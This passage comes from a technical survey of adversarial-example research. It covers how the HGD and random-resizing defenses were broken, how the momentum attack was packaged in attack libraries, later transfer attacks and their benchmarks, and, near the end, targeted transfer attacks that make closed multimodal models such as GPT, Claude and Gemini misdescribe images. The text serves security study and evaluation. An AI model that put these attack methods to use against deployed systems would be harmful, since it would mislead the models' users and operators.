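The second-placed defense, which resizes each image and places it in a frame at random, failed in 2018 too. Xie and colleagues had tested it against attackers who knew about the randomization. In their strongest test, the attacker made an image that fooled the classifier under all of 21 fixed combinations of size and position. An Inception v3 with the defense kept 32.8% accuracy on images it had originally labelled correctly. Xie and colleagues dismissed an attack on many more combinations as computationally impossible.

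Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, found a way around the problem. At every step, their attack draws new random sizes and positions, computes a gradient for each, and moves the image in the average direction:

∇ E[J(f(t(x)), y)] ≈ (1/n) Σᵢ ∇J(f(tᵢ(x)), y)

Here t is a random transformation and t₁ to tₙ are the samples drawn at that step. The method, called expectation over transformation, does not need to try every combination, because drawing new samples at each of many steps keeps the image from overfitting to any fixed set. Sangxia Huang's runner-up attack in the contest had averaged gradients over random warps for a similar reason.

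At ε of about 8, this attack reduced accuracy from 32.8% to zero. It also made the classifier give a chosen label every time, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if it worked on all ten random draws. Uesato and colleagues independently attacked the average loss in the same way and reduced accuracy from 36% to about 1% at ε = 2. Both groups tested the randomization without the adversarially trained network that Xie and colleagues had used in the contest, so the results show that random resizing is weak but don't give the contest entry's exact accuracy.

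Random resizing, unlike HGD, made the gradient from one random draw a poor guide to the gradient from the next. Athalye and colleagues called this "obfuscated gradients," meaning gradient masking that results from a defense's design. They found obfuscated gradients in seven of nine defenses accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine learning conference, and broke six of these completely and one partially.

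### Adaptive attacks become the standard test

Athalye and colleagues concluded from these failures that anyone who proposes a defense should also try to break it with an adaptive attack. An adaptive attacker starts after the defense is final, knows how it works, and is bound only by the stated threat model, such as the limit on ε. The researchers also argued that a convincing threat model should let the attacker know the architecture and training method and send queries, none of which the 2017 contest allowed.

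They proposed a stricter way of scoring several attacks as well. The contest's worst-case score first averages each attack over all images and then takes the attack with the lowest accuracy:

minₐ meanₓ [ f(a(x)) = y ]

Athalye and colleagues recommended choosing the most successful attack separately for each image, and only then averaging:

meanₓ minₐ [ f(a(x)) = y ]

An image now counts as correct only if the defense labels it correctly under every attack. A defense's score under this rule can't exceed its accuracy against the single most effective attack, so TSAIL's defense would have scored at most 11.8%, and probably less. The successor contest in 2018 used the same principle.

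Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, two of the 2017 contest's organizers, soon helped write rules of this kind. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019), which they co-wrote, recommends practices for testing defenses. It says that others quickly show most published defenses to be wrong, and attributes much of this to the difficulty of evaluating security.

*On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) reports that the share of defenses whose authors tested them with adaptive attacks rose from almost zero in 2017 to a third in 2018 and nearly all by 2020. The defenses did not become correspondingly secure. The paper examines 13 defenses from leading conferences, nearly all published with an adaptive evaluation, and reports attacks that substantially reduced the accuracy of every one.

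The main fault was that researchers often tested their defenses with attacks that had beaten earlier ones, without adapting the attacks. Tramèr and colleagues argued that no automatic procedure could replace adapting attacks by hand. Their successful attacks were usually simpler than those in the original papers. They repeatedly recommended attacking the full defense, including any preprocessing, whenever it is differentiable, as the attacks on HGD had done two years earlier.

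### Denoising after HGD

Researchers kept using denoisers, but changed how they trained or tested them. Some put denoising layers inside the classifier and trained the whole network on adversarial examples. These training attacks targeted the denoising layers too, unlike the ones used to train HGD. Others combined a denoiser with randomized smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of an image and takes the most common label. If that label wins by a large enough margin, then provably no attack within a certain distance of the original image can change it, including attacks the designer didn't anticipate.

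Two later methods stay closer to HGD's design, in which a separate network cleans the image before classification. The Neural Representation Purifier (NRP) is trained to bring a network's internal responses to the attacked image closer to its responses to the clean one. Its loss resembles HGD's, but its training is self-supervised. DiffPure uses a diffusion model, the kind of network behind many image generators. It adds noise to the image, which should drown out the perturbation, and then removes the noise step by step with the model. Unlike HGD, it relies on a model trained for another purpose and needs no attacked images for training. These similarities don't show that either method came from HGD, especially as denoising defenses go back at least to 2014.

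Researchers now use HGD mainly to test new attacks. *Latent Transfer Attack* (Shaar, Shaulov and colleagues, 2026) includes it among five "widely-used defense pipelines", and the review of defenses in *Perspective-Invariant Attack with Enhanced Transferability of Adversarial Examples* (2026) starts with it. Shaar and colleagues made adversarial examples on undefended surrogates at ε = 16 and ran them through each defense. The table gives the success rates, in percent, of three of the eight attacks they tested, with a ResNet-50 as the surrogate. GI-FGSM is a momentum attack, BFA disrupts a network's internal features, and LTA, their own method, searches the compressed representation of an image generator.

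| Defense | GI-FGSM | BFA | LTA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial training | 40.9 | 44.8 | 57.6 |
| HGD | 25.2 | 77.4 | 91.3 |
| NRP | 37.7 | 57.7 | 77.3 |
| Randomized smoothing | 29.1 | 32.8 | 64.1 |
| DiffPure | 15.9 | 26.9 | 63.9 |

HGD did better than three of the other defenses against GI-FGSM but was the worst of the five against the two stronger attacks. Over all eight attacks and three surrogates, it was the easiest defense to fool in 20 of the 24 combinations, and DiffPure beat it in every one. These results fit Liao and colleagues' own warning that the denoiser depends on how well its training set represents the attacks it will meet. LTA's figures need some caution because it penalizes changes larger than ε but doesn't forbid them. But the other attacks also fooled HGD on up to 87.9% of images without taking the denoiser into account, so it is no longer a strong defense even in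 the setting where it won.

DiffPure's better results here also come from attacks that ignore it. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) reports a test much closer to Carlini and Wagner's limited-knowledge attack. The attacker has one diffusion-based purifier, runs a PGD-style attack through it, and uses the resulting images against other purifiers. At ε = 4, the images transferred across diffusion-based purifiers, including DiffPure, which visibly changed them but left them adversarial. The comparison did not include HGD, but the result supports Athalye and Carlini's view that knowing the type of defense can be enough, at least for purifiers that work in similar ways.

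No other approach has clearly solved the problem. Chattopadhyay, Basit and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems*, conclude that defenses tend to work against particular types of attack and that none covers them all. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) says adversarial training holds up under adaptive attack, but notes that it scales poorly to large models, lowers accuracy on clean images, and gives little protection against kinds of perturbation it was not trained on. Randomized smoothing provably protects against changes up to a certain size, but that size is typically smaller than changes a person would fail to notice.

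## How the momentum attack entered standard software libraries

HGD failed within months of the contest, but the Tsinghua team's attack became one of the tools researchers use to test defenses. Two libraries of attack programs, CleverHans and Foolbox, included it by about mid-2018. Dong and colleagues had written in the attack paper's abstract that they hoped their methods would "serve as a benchmark" for models and defenses. For that, other people had to be able to run the attack without rewriting it, which the libraries made possible. But the libraries distributed only the momentum algorithm, without the ensemble of networks the team had used in the contest.

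### Why researchers share attack code

A defense's score depends partly on how the attack was programmed. If one team reports that its classifier keeps 80% accuracy under I-FGSM, and another reports 60% for a different classifier, the first classifier may be more robust, or the first team may have programmed the attack incorrectly. *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2016) gives this problem as the reason for CleverHans, a free collection of attack programs that anyone can run on their own model. If both teams use the same program with the same settings, the difference in accuracy must come from the classifiers.

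The report first appeared in 2016 and was revised in June 2018 for version 2.1.0 of the library. It asks researchers to state the version number, the attacks and every setting. Fixing a bug that has affected any benchmark figure counts as a major change and raises the first part of the version number. Only figures produced under the same major version are comparable.

A shared library reduces programming errors, but researchers still have to choose an attack that suits the defense. Papernot and colleagues therefore go too far when they write that researchers who use CleverHans "can be assured" that high accuracy means a robust model. HGD had scored well against correctly programmed attacks only because those attacks were computed without the denoiser.

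### The CleverHans entry

Version 2.1.0 contains 11 attacks, including FGSM, I-FGSM, PGD and an attack by Carlini and Wagner. The Tsinghua attack is listed separately as the momentum iterative method (MIM). Papernot and colleagues credit the method, "applied to an ensemble of models", with first place in both attack tracks. They describe momentum as a way to accelerate gradient descent and don't mention transfer, the Tsinghua team's reason for using it.

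The people who invented the attack also added it to CleverHans. Dong, Liao and colleagues write on the page for their contest code, "We also implement this method in Cleverhans." Yinpeng Dong, the attack paper's first author, is one of the CleverHans report's 26 authors. Eight of the others list Google Brain affiliations, including Alexey Kurakin and Ian Goodfellow, who had organized the contest. The report's authors also include Cihang Xie and Zhishuai Zhang of iyswim, the team that finished second to TSAIL in the defense track, and Nicholas Carlini and Jonathan Uesato, who had both helped to break HGD earlier that year.

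This is good evidence that leading researchers accepted the attack as a standard test. The winning team supplied the code, so it is weaker evidence that those researchers sought the attack out.

The report lists Dong's affiliation as National Tsing Hua University, in Taiwan. This appears to be a mistake for Tsinghua University in Beijing, because the code page links to a dataset in Dong's directory on Tsinghua's web server.

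In the CleverHans code, the attack takes one model and a batch of images. It follows the published algorithm closely, except that it divides each gradient by the average of its entries' absolute values, while Dong and colleagues divide by the sum. This makes every gradient larger by the same factor, the number of entries, so the signs of the running total don't change. If the user doesn't supply labels, the program takes the network's own prediction as the true class, so it can run on unlabelled images like those in the contest.

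### Foolbox and IBM's toolbox

Foolbox adopted the attack at about the same time. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of Foolbox Native* lists it in version 1.2.0, from around mid-2018, together with PGD and a rewritten I-FGSM. Jonas Rauber, who published that release, also co-wrote the CleverHans report and helped organize the 2018 successor contest, so the two libraries' communities overlapped somewhat.

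Foolbox runs the attack differently. According to Foolbox's *Gradient-based attacks*, the program treats the user's ε only as a starting point. By default, it searches for the smallest ε that still fools the model, in up to 20 rounds, and stops each run as soon as the label changes. This is useful for finding the smallest change that fools a particular network. It works poorly for making examples to fool an unknown network, because the image ends up barely past the surrogate's decision boundary, and Liu and colleagues had found that examples with very small changes transferred badly. To imitate the contest attack, a user has to turn off both the search and the early stop.

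IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox (ART) is broader than either library. Besides altered inputs, it covers poisoned training data, theft of models through queries, and attacks on the privacy of training data. According to IBM Research's *Adversarial Robustness Toolbox*, IBM started the project and later donated it to the Linux Foundation's AI branch.

ART added the momentum attack in version 1.11.0, released in 2022, about four years after the other two libraries. NewReleases' *ART 1.11.0* lists it beside an option to add momentum to ART's existing PGD attacks. ART may have added it late because momentum helps little when users have full access to the model they are testing. In Dong and colleagues' experiments, I-FGSM, which doesn't use momentum, fooled the model used to craft the adversarial examples almost every time.

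The ART version may not have worked properly for everyone. In an April 2024 bug report, *Attack > Evasion > Momentum Iterative Method*, eliegoudout wrote that the attack "is actually only BIM", another name for I-FGSM. One part of the code was supposed to change a running total stored by another part, but this didn't always happen, apparently because of how TensorFlow, one of the supported frameworks, handles such changes. If the total never carries over, each step uses only the latest gradient.

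A white-box test would probably not reveal the fault, because both attacks succeed almost every time on the network used to generate the adversarial examples. The fault would show up in a transfer test, where momentum had roughly doubled I-FGSM's success rate in the team's experiments. The bug report suggested a more direct check: adding an automatic test with a different decay factor. NewReleases' *ART 1.18.0* lists a fix for a gradient-scaling problem raised in the same report, but no fix for the momentum fault.

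### Library defaults and the contest entry

Three other libraries for comparison are Torchattacks, a set of attacks for the PyTorch framework; ARES, from Tsinghua's own machine learning group; and MindArmour, Huawei's security library for its MindSpore framework. MindSpore's *Source code for mindarmour.adv_robustness.attacks.iterative_gradient_method* includes the momentum attack and cites the Tsinghua paper.

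The table compares their default settings with those of TSAIL's non-targeted entry. The libraries define ε and the step size as fractions of the pixel range, but the table shows them on the 0 to 255 scale.

| Program | ε | Step size | Steps | Decay factor μ | Networks attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TSAIL's contest entry | 4, 8, 12 or 16 | ε/10 | 10 | 1.0 | 8 |
| CleverHans | 76.5 | 15.3 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
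| Foolbox 2.3 | 76.5, then searched | 15.3, then scaled with ε | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| Torchattacks | 8 | 2 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 |
| ARES | 4 | 1 | 20 | 1.0 | 1 |
| MindArmour | 76.5 | 25.5 | 5 | 1.0 | 1 |

All five libraries kept the decay factor of 1.0 that worked best in the team's experiments. Their perturbation limits vary, and CleverHans, Foolbox and MindArmour default to 0.3 of the pixel range, nearly five times the contest's maximum. A limit of 0.3 is common in tests on small images of handwritten digits, but the change would be obvious on a photograph. Two researchers who report results under "MIM with default settings" may therefore have run very different tests, which is why Papernot and colleagues ask for the settings as well as the attack's name.

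The step size can cause a less obvious problem. If a CleverHans user sets ε to 16 to match the contest but changes nothing else, the step size stays at 15.3, and the first step moves almost every pixel value nearly as far as the limit allows. The attack therefore starts out close to FGSM, and any later change of direction moves a pixel value across about half of the allowed range in one step. To match the contest entry, the user also has to reduce the step size to 1.6.

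Even with suitable values, the library versions take larger steps relative to ε than TSAIL did. With the defaults in Torchattacks or ARES, a pixel value can reach the limit in four steps instead of ten, and the program clips any further movement. Larger steps don't necessarily make the attack worse, since later tests found that several momentum attacks transferred better with steps larger than ε/T.

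The missing ensemble matters more because, in Dong and colleagues' experiments, using an ensemble clearly raised the success rate even when the attack already used momentum. None of the library versions includes TSAIL's eight networks or a rule for combining them, so someone who tests a defense with the library version and a single surrogate may underestimate the attack that won the contest.

A programmer can restore the ensemble without changing the attack. CleverHans accepts any function that turns an image into class probabilities, so a short function can run several networks, average their logits and apply softmax. The library then attacks the combination as if it were one network. But the user has to find suitable networks, make sure they accept the same input and choose each one's weight in the average. The Tsinghua team's code page is more convenient because it links to the eight contest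 models.

The libraries also encourage a different use of the attack from the one in the contest. Tsinghua's team won without any access to the target, but the program in ARES, which also comes from Tsinghua, is labeled "white-box". The label is accurate, since the program needs the gradients of the model it attacks. For a transfer attack, users have to take the finished images to another model themselves. Foolbox did offer some help with this step. Ecosyste.ms lists a tool for black-box transfer attacks in version 0.6, which came out in 2017, before the momentum attack existed.

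MindArmour's second momentum attack is another library attack with a missing ingredient. It should randomly resize the image at each step, an idea from a later paper by Xie and colleagues. The code checks for the resizing setting among the module's global variables, but the setting is stored elsewhere, so the check always fails and the image is never resized. Users get an ordinary momentum attack under another name. Their results can be compared with each other because they come from the same program, but they don't measure the performance of the attack it names.

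### The state of the libraries in 2026

In 2026, the momentum attack was still available in general-purpose libraries, but some of these had become less active. As of June 2026, ART's latest release was still version 1.20.1, which AppSec Santa, a site that reviews security tools, dates to July 2025. Release Alert's *Trusted-AI/adversarial-robustness-toolbox* counts 67 releases and lists a critical vulnerability in every version up to 1.20.1, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. The flaw is in a component, unrelated to the momentum attack, that loads model files without a safety restriction, so a malicious file could run its own code on the user's computer.

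Foolbox's developers rewrote the library from scratch in 2020, and it isn't clear whether the new version includes the momentum attack. The attack list in the new version's online documentation omits it, but that list is out of date, since it also omits an attack the developers added around 2022. The latest release, 3.3.4, dates from about 2024.

A later version of CleverHans' documentation, *attacks module*, still mentions the contest win and gives the same default settings. It describes a program built on TensorFlow sessions, which TensorFlow stopped using by default in 2019. Huawei's MindArmour also remains available, and MindSpore's documentation for the development version still includes the module of iterative attacks.

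### Why the defense stayed out

CleverHans 2.1.0 lists 11 attacks but only one defense, adversarial training. The user passes one of the library's attacks to the training function, which averages the loss on clean images with the loss on attacked ones. Users can therefore also train a defense with the momentum attack. The library does not include HGD, which seems to have remained in the Tsinghua team's code release and in the programs other researchers use to test new attacks.

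Papernot and colleagues explain where they put defenses in the code by writing that "all defenses currently proposed modify the learning algorithm" of the model. This was no longer true in June 2018. HGD leaves the classifier's training unchanged, and so does the random resizing that Xie and Zhang, who also co-wrote the CleverHans report, had entered in the contest. The sentence may be left over from the 2016 version. CleverHans left out a whole family of defenses that alter the input, so HGD's absence wasn't necessarily a judgment on HGD.

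HGD had been broken, which would have been a good reason to leave it out of CleverHans. The library was meant partly for developers who wanted to make their models more robust, and Carlini and Uesato, who co-wrote the CleverHans report, had helped to break HGD. Version 2.1.0 does include SPSA, a gradient-free attack from the DeepMind study that broke HGD. Uesato and colleagues had used it on defenses that block ordinary gradients.

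HGD was also much harder to package than the momentum attack. The core of the attack is a loop of about a dozen lines that needs no training and works on any network whose gradients the user can compute. HGD relies on a denoiser, which is a trained U-net. To protect a classifier for another kind of image, a developer would have to generate a new set of attacked images, choose a layer of the classifier to guide the training, and train the denoiser. A library could supply the training program, but the developer would still have to do most of the work.

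A library could instead offer the trained denoiser as a download. This might have been practical for ImageNet photographs, since the denoiser trained with Inception v3 had worked almost as well when placed in front of a ResNet. In early 2019, Foolbox 1.8.0 introduced a "model zoo" that could load trained models and defenses from public code repositories. By then, however, researchers had broken HGD, so a downloaded copy would have been useful mainly as a target for new attacks.

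## Transfer attacks from 2018 to 2026: what was kept and what was replaced

The standard libraries still offer MI-FGSM almost as the Tsinghua team wrote it, but researchers have been modifying the algorithm since 2018. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, the review from February 2026, covers more than a hundred transfer attacks. Many of them keep the momentum rule and change only the gradient that goes into it. Writing G for that gradient makes the changes easy to compare:

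gₜ₊₁ = μ · gₜ + G / ‖G‖₁

xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + α · sign(gₜ₊₁))

In MI-FGSM, G is ∇J(xₜ, y), the gradient at the current image.

### New ways to compute the gradient

Input diversity (DI-FGSM) comes from Cihang Xie, Zhishuai Zhang and colleagues, whose random resizing had taken second place in the contest's defense track. They turned the same resizing and padding, written here as R, into an attack by applying it before each gradient:

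G = ∇J(R(xₜ), y)

R changes from step to step, so the perturbation has to work at many sizes and positions. Sangxia Huang's random warping served the same purpose in the contest.

Yinpeng Dong, Jun Zhu and two colleagues published the translation-invariant attack (TI-FGSM) in 2019. They wanted perturbations that still work when the picture moves by a few pixels. Computing a gradient for every shifted copy would be slow, but in a convolutional network, shifting the image roughly shifts the gradient by the same amount. Averaging over the copies is therefore close to blurring a single gradient:

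G = W ∗ ∇J(xₜ, y)

W is a small grid of weights shaped like a bell curve, and ∗ replaces each entry of the gradient with a weighted average of its neighbors.

Jiadong Lin and colleagues proposed two changes in 2019. The first uses Nesterov momentum (NI-FGSM), which computes the gradient a little further along the direction in which the attack is already moving:

G = ∇J(xₜ + α · μ · gₜ, y)

If the accumulated direction is about to overshoot, the gradient at the point ahead can correct it one step earlier. Their second change is scale invariance (SI-FGSM), where "scale" refers to pixel intensity and not to the size of the picture:

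G = (1/m) · Σᵢ ∇J(sᵢ · xₜ, y)

Each factor sᵢ multiplies every pixel value. A network usually gives a dimmed photograph the same label as the original, so the copies work somewhat like extra surrogates that need no training.

Variance tuning (VMI-FGSM) corrects the gradient using other points near the current image:

G = ∇J(xₜ, y) + V(xₜ),  where V(xₜ) = E[∇J(x′, y)] − ∇J(xₜ, y)

Here x′ is a random point in the neighborhood and E is the average over such points. In the review's formula, the two copies of ∇J(xₜ, y) cancel, leaving the average gradient over the neighborhood. A single gradient may reflect a quirk of the surrogate at that exact image, and averaging reduces its effect. This takes a lot of computation. In *Beyond Attack Success Rate*, Curl, Ampomah and colleagues (2026) followed the original method and sampled 20 neighbors at every step.

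Later attacks look for flat regions, where the loss stays high all around the adversarial example. Reverse adversarial perturbation (RAP) states this aim directly:

maximize over x′:  min J(x′ + n, y)  over all n with ‖n‖∞ ≤ εₙ

For each candidate x′, RAP finds the small change n that weakens the attack most, then adjusts x′ to raise the loss at x′ + n. Suppose the surrogate's loss is 5 at one candidate but drops to 1 a short distance away, while it is 4 everywhere around another candidate. MI-FGSM would select the first and RAP the second. Another network's loss surface will have slightly different peaks, so the second candidate is more likely to fool that network.

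Two other attacks have the same aim. PGN penalizes large gradients, because the loss changes little where the gradient is small. MEF samples the neighborhood to estimate its worst points, then raises the loss there.

Dong and colleagues predicted in 2018 that techniques that help networks generalize would also help adversarial examples transfer, and their prediction has held up well. Random resizing and dimming are ordinary ways to augment training data, and researchers have long associated flat regions of the training loss with better generalization.

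### The February 2026 ranking

The reviewers also tested the attacks under shared conditions. They used a ResNet-50 as the surrogate, set ε to 16, and ran each non-targeted attack for ten iterations on 1,000 ImageNet-compatible images. They then tested the attacked images on seven other undefended networks and five defenses. Three of the networks are convolutional. The other four, including ViT and Swin, are vision transformers, which split an image into patches and learn how the patches relate to one another.

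The table gives the percentage of images that each target mislabelled. The last column averages all 12 targets and excludes the surrogate, which every iterative attack listed fooled at least 97.8% of the time.

| Attack | VGG-16 | Inception v3 | ViT | Swin | HGD | DiffPure | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 54.6 | 32.8 | 11.9 | 19.4 | 8.8 | 15.8 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 36.5 | 17.7 | 7.5 | 15.7 | 5.9 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
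| MI-FGSM | 57.9 | 37.4 | 14.5 | 28.1 | 17.9 | 13.3 | 33.1 |
| TI-FGSM | 57.9 | 38.9 | 15.3 | 19.0 | 25.4 | 32.3 | 33.9 |
| NI-FGSM | 66.5 | 38.9 | 15.4 | 29.7 | 18.2 | 12.7 | 35.0 |
| SI-FGSM | 70.2 | 52.1 | 24.5 | 43.5 | 35.6 | 17.7 | 43.5 |
| DI-FGSM | 71.0 | 57.1 | 27.5 | 45.3 | 42.0 | 19.9 | 45.6 |
| VMI-FGSM | 70.8 | 57.3 | 31.9 | 53.5 | 47.5 | 22.9 | 48.8 |
| RAP | 87.8 | 63.0 | 23.8 | 53.7 | 26.5 | 21.0 | 49.8 |
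| PGN | 88.7 | 85.5 | 50.1 | 73.6 | 75.2 | 44.5 | 68.2 |
| MEF | 95.3 | 91.4 | 68.4 | 88.3 | 86.7 | 44.3 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 98.8 | 98.7 | 90.6 | 96.3 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 90.4 |

The 2017 findings about the older attacks hold on these newer targets. I-FGSM transfers worse than FGSM on all 12, and adding momentum still reverses that loss. But MI-FGSM now looks weak, fooling only 14.5% of images on ViT, while MEF, the best attack that changes only how it computes the gradient, fools 68.4%.

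OPS does best overall. It applies many transformations and random perturbations to the image and accumulates the gradients. Attacks that transform the image generally beat those that only refine the gradient, though the two groups overlap. The benchmark runs the transformation attacks on top of MI-FGSM unless they have their own optimization procedure, so momentum is still the default.

HGD is the only one of the contest's leading defenses in the benchmark. The translation-invariant attack, which blurs the gradient, fooled it on 25.4% of images, compared with 17.9% for MI-FGSM. Against DiffPure, blurring raised the success rate from 13.3% to 32.3%. But it helped little on undefended networks, and on Swin it lowered the success rate by nine percentage points. Smoother perturbations probably survive cleaning better but are no closer to the patterns an unfamiliar network responds to. Random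 resizing worked better than blurring against HGD, and OPS fooled HGD about as often as it fooled an undefended Inception v3.

Adversarial training held up best. MI-FGSM's success rate against it was 40.6% and OPS's was 60.9%. Most of each figure is probably the network's ordinary error rate, because the benchmark counts every wrong label as a success and even I-FGSM scored 39.7%. If so, OPS, the strongest attack, added only about 20 points.

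### Why so many newer attacks lose to VMI-FGSM

The review lists 21 gradient-based attacks after VMI-FGSM. Ten of them have a lower average than VMI-FGSM, and three of those ten are also below MI-FGSM. Of the 18 transformation attacks listed after DI-FGSM, five have a lower average than DI-FGSM.

The reviewers blame unfair comparisons. Researchers often compared new attacks with weak baselines and left out stronger existing ones. Some compared a new image transformation with gradient-based attacks, which usually do worse, instead of with other transformations. The choice of targets also matters. RAP is 17 points ahead of VMI-FGSM on VGG-16 but 21 points behind on HGD, so an honest test on too few targets could show either attack to be better.

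The benchmark is also limited because it fixes the number of iterations but not the number of gradients per iteration. With 20 neighbors, VMI-FGSM computes roughly 200 gradients per image, while MI-FGSM computes ten. Variance tuning would have been far too slow for TSAIL's non-targeted entry, which already used most of the contest's time limit. Part of the progress since 2018 therefore comes from spending more computation on each image. Extra iterations alone would not have produced this progress, since I-FGSM's transfer got worse with more steps in Dong and colleagues' experiments. The additional gradients help when they come from different points or different versions of the image.

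A comparison on medical images seems to contradict the ranking. Curl and colleagues tested seven attacks on four datasets, with ε from 2 to 32, and found that momentum, Nesterov momentum and variance tuning made almost no difference. Every attack that used one surrogate fooled the other networks 80.5% to 81.4% of the time, while an ensemble attack reached 92.3%.

Both findings are doubtful. The networks were trained on ImageNet and not fine-tuned on medical images, so they may have mislabelled many images even without an attack, which would hide differences between methods. The ensemble attack combined all the surrogates in a family of networks, and the same networks served as targets. It therefore seems to have had access to its targets, which a transfer attack is not supposed to have.

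### Replacing the sign step

The attacks described so far keep MI-FGSM's second line, in which every pixel value moves by the same α. Tao, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*, keep the momentum and replace the sign. Their attack, AdaMI, divides the running total for each pixel value by its typical recent size:

vₜ₊₁ = β · vₜ + (1 − β) · (gₜ₊₁)²

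xₜ₊₁ = Clip(xₜ + αₜ · gₜ₊₁ / √(vₜ₊₁ + δ))

The first line keeps a running average of the squared total, and a larger β gives older values more weight. The constant δ prevents division by zero. If β and δ are both zero, the fraction is always 1 or −1 and the step is the same as MI-FGSM's.

With a larger β, the size of the running total affects how far each pixel value moves. Suppose v has settled at 1 for some pixel value and the running total then shrinks to 0.1. MI-FGSM still moves that value by the full α, while AdaMI with β = 0.9 moves it by about a tenth of α. TSAIL's targeted entry had already made the step depend on the total's size to some extent.

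Tao and colleagues argue mainly from optimization theory. Methods that follow only the sign of the gradient can fail to settle at the best point even on simple convex problems, which have no misleading local optima. Tao and colleagues prove that AdaMI converges at the optimal rate on convex problems. A network's loss is not convex in the pixels, so the proof doesn't establish that AdaMI finds better adversarial examples, let alone ones that transfer. They rely on experiments for that, and report better transfer with less visible perturbations.

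Changing the step rule has so far made much less difference than changing where the gradient comes from. The 2026 benchmark does not include AdaMI but includes two earlier attacks that replace the sign with adaptive steps. AdaMSI-FGM averaged 34.9% on the 12 targets and AI-FGTM 31.0%, compared with 33.1% for MI-FGSM.

### The same images through a different input pipeline

A real system may crop or resize an image before passing it to its network. In *Wrong Input, Wrong Threshold*, Parlayıcı, Aptoula and Saygın (2026) measured how much this affects perturbations that people could add to their own photographs to avoid face recognition. An attack succeeded if the system no longer matched the altered photograph to the clean one. They made the adversarial examples on three recognition networks at ε = 16 and tested them on a fourth, holding out each network in turn.

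Most published work since 2022 shrinks the whole photograph to the network's input size. Deployed systems instead find the face, line up the eyes, nose and mouth with a template, and crop. The researchers ran the same altered files through both pipelines. In a separate test, they kept the whole photograph but shifted the points where the program samples it by half a pixel of the shrunken image. The last column gives the loss from this shift alone.

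| Attack | Success, whole photograph | Success, aligned face | Loss from half-pixel shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 60.2% | 38.3% | 31.0 points |
| TI-FGSM | 64.7% | 46.8% | 3.2 points |
| DI-FGSM | 75.1% | 64.3% | 6.4 points |

MI-FGSM's measured success rate fell by more than a third even though the images were unchanged. The drop was larger in a run with 1,000 photographs, from 54.8% to 24.4%. Parlayıcı and colleagues found that the size of the loss depended on how they prepared the images for the surrogates.

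Cropping away part of the perturbation explains little of this. When the researchers introduced the changes one at a time, MI-FGSM lost 4.7 points from cropping and 26.6 from resampling. The aligned face is about 1.28 times larger when it reaches the network, so the network's input is computed from different pixels of the photograph. MI-FGSM's perturbation is largely fine noise that depends on the exact sampling positions. Some of its apparent transfer came from the surrogates and the target sampling the photograph in the same way.

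The results for the other two attacks fit this explanation. TI-FGSM blurs its gradients, which makes the perturbations smoother, so the half-pixel shift hardly affects them, though resizing still does. DI-FGSM randomly resizes the image while generating the adversarial example, and it loses the least effectiveness in the full pipeline. Random resizing had already worked as a defense in the contest, which suggested the same weakness.

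An attacker who expects the alignment step can avoid most of the loss. Including that step in the gradient computation raised MI-FGSM's success on aligned faces from 24.4% to 74.6%. Without it, average success on three newer recognizers that had not served as surrogates fell from 40.9% to 1.9%. A transfer rate measured with identical input pipelines can therefore be much higher than the rate against a deployed system, but it would be unsafe to rely on the mismatch as a defense.

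### Targeted attacks on closed multimodal models

A multimodal language model accepts images as well as text and answers in sentences. Closed models, such as the GPT, Claude and Gemini series, run on their companies' servers, so outsiders cannot compute the models' gradients. Transfer from downloadable models is one way to attack these closed models.

Tsinghua team members Yinpeng Dong and Jun Zhu took up this problem early, studying adversarial images against Google's chatbot Bard with colleagues in 2023. *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Jia, Qin and colleagues, 2026) cites that study among the evidence that such models are vulnerable. Both studies altered photographs from the 2017 contest, which have stayed in use longer than most of the contest's programs.

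The newer attacks are targeted, but the target is a second photograph instead of a label. The attacker alters the first photograph so that a model describes it as if it showed the second. The surrogates are image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, or features, that represent its content. Several come from CLIP, a system trained to match pictures with captions. With K encoders fₖ, weights wₖ and a target photograph z, the basic aim is to minimize

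Σₖ wₖ · (1 − cos(fₖ(x′), fₖ(z)))

where cos is the cosine similarity between two sets of features. The newest attacks also match features from parts of the two images.

Jia and colleagues made the examples on five encoders at ε = 16 and tested them in August 2026 on five closed models, using 1,000 pairs of photographs. Each model described the altered image and the target image in at most 25 words, and GPT-4o rated the two descriptions' similarity from 0 to 1. A rating of 0.5 or more counted as a success. The table compares their attack, IAU-FOA, with two others from 2026.

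| Model | M-Attack-v2 | MPCAttack | IAU-FOA |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 24.5% | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 31.5% | 61.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.6% | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.9% | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 55.3% | 71.3% | 81.2% |

Attacks improved quickly between 2025 and 2026. In the same researchers' tests on six slightly older closed models, IAU-FOA averaged 75.0%, while two attacks from 2025, M-Attack and FOA, averaged 34.8% and 39.7%.

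Jia and colleagues had chosen some of IAU-FOA's settings by checking which worked best on those six models, so that test was not strictly blind. The five models in the table are a better test because they were not used for tuning. IAU-FOA averaged 66.7% on them. The two rival attacks' results fell further, so IAU-FOA's lower figure probably reflects harder targets more than overfitting.

The success criterion has a large effect on the reported success rate. Under GPT-4o's instructions, a rating between 0.5 and 0.7 can mean that both descriptions have the same subject but one takes a different perspective or leaves out details. *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) used the same ε and a similar scoring method, and reported these success rates for its attack, PRAF-Attack, at several cut-offs:

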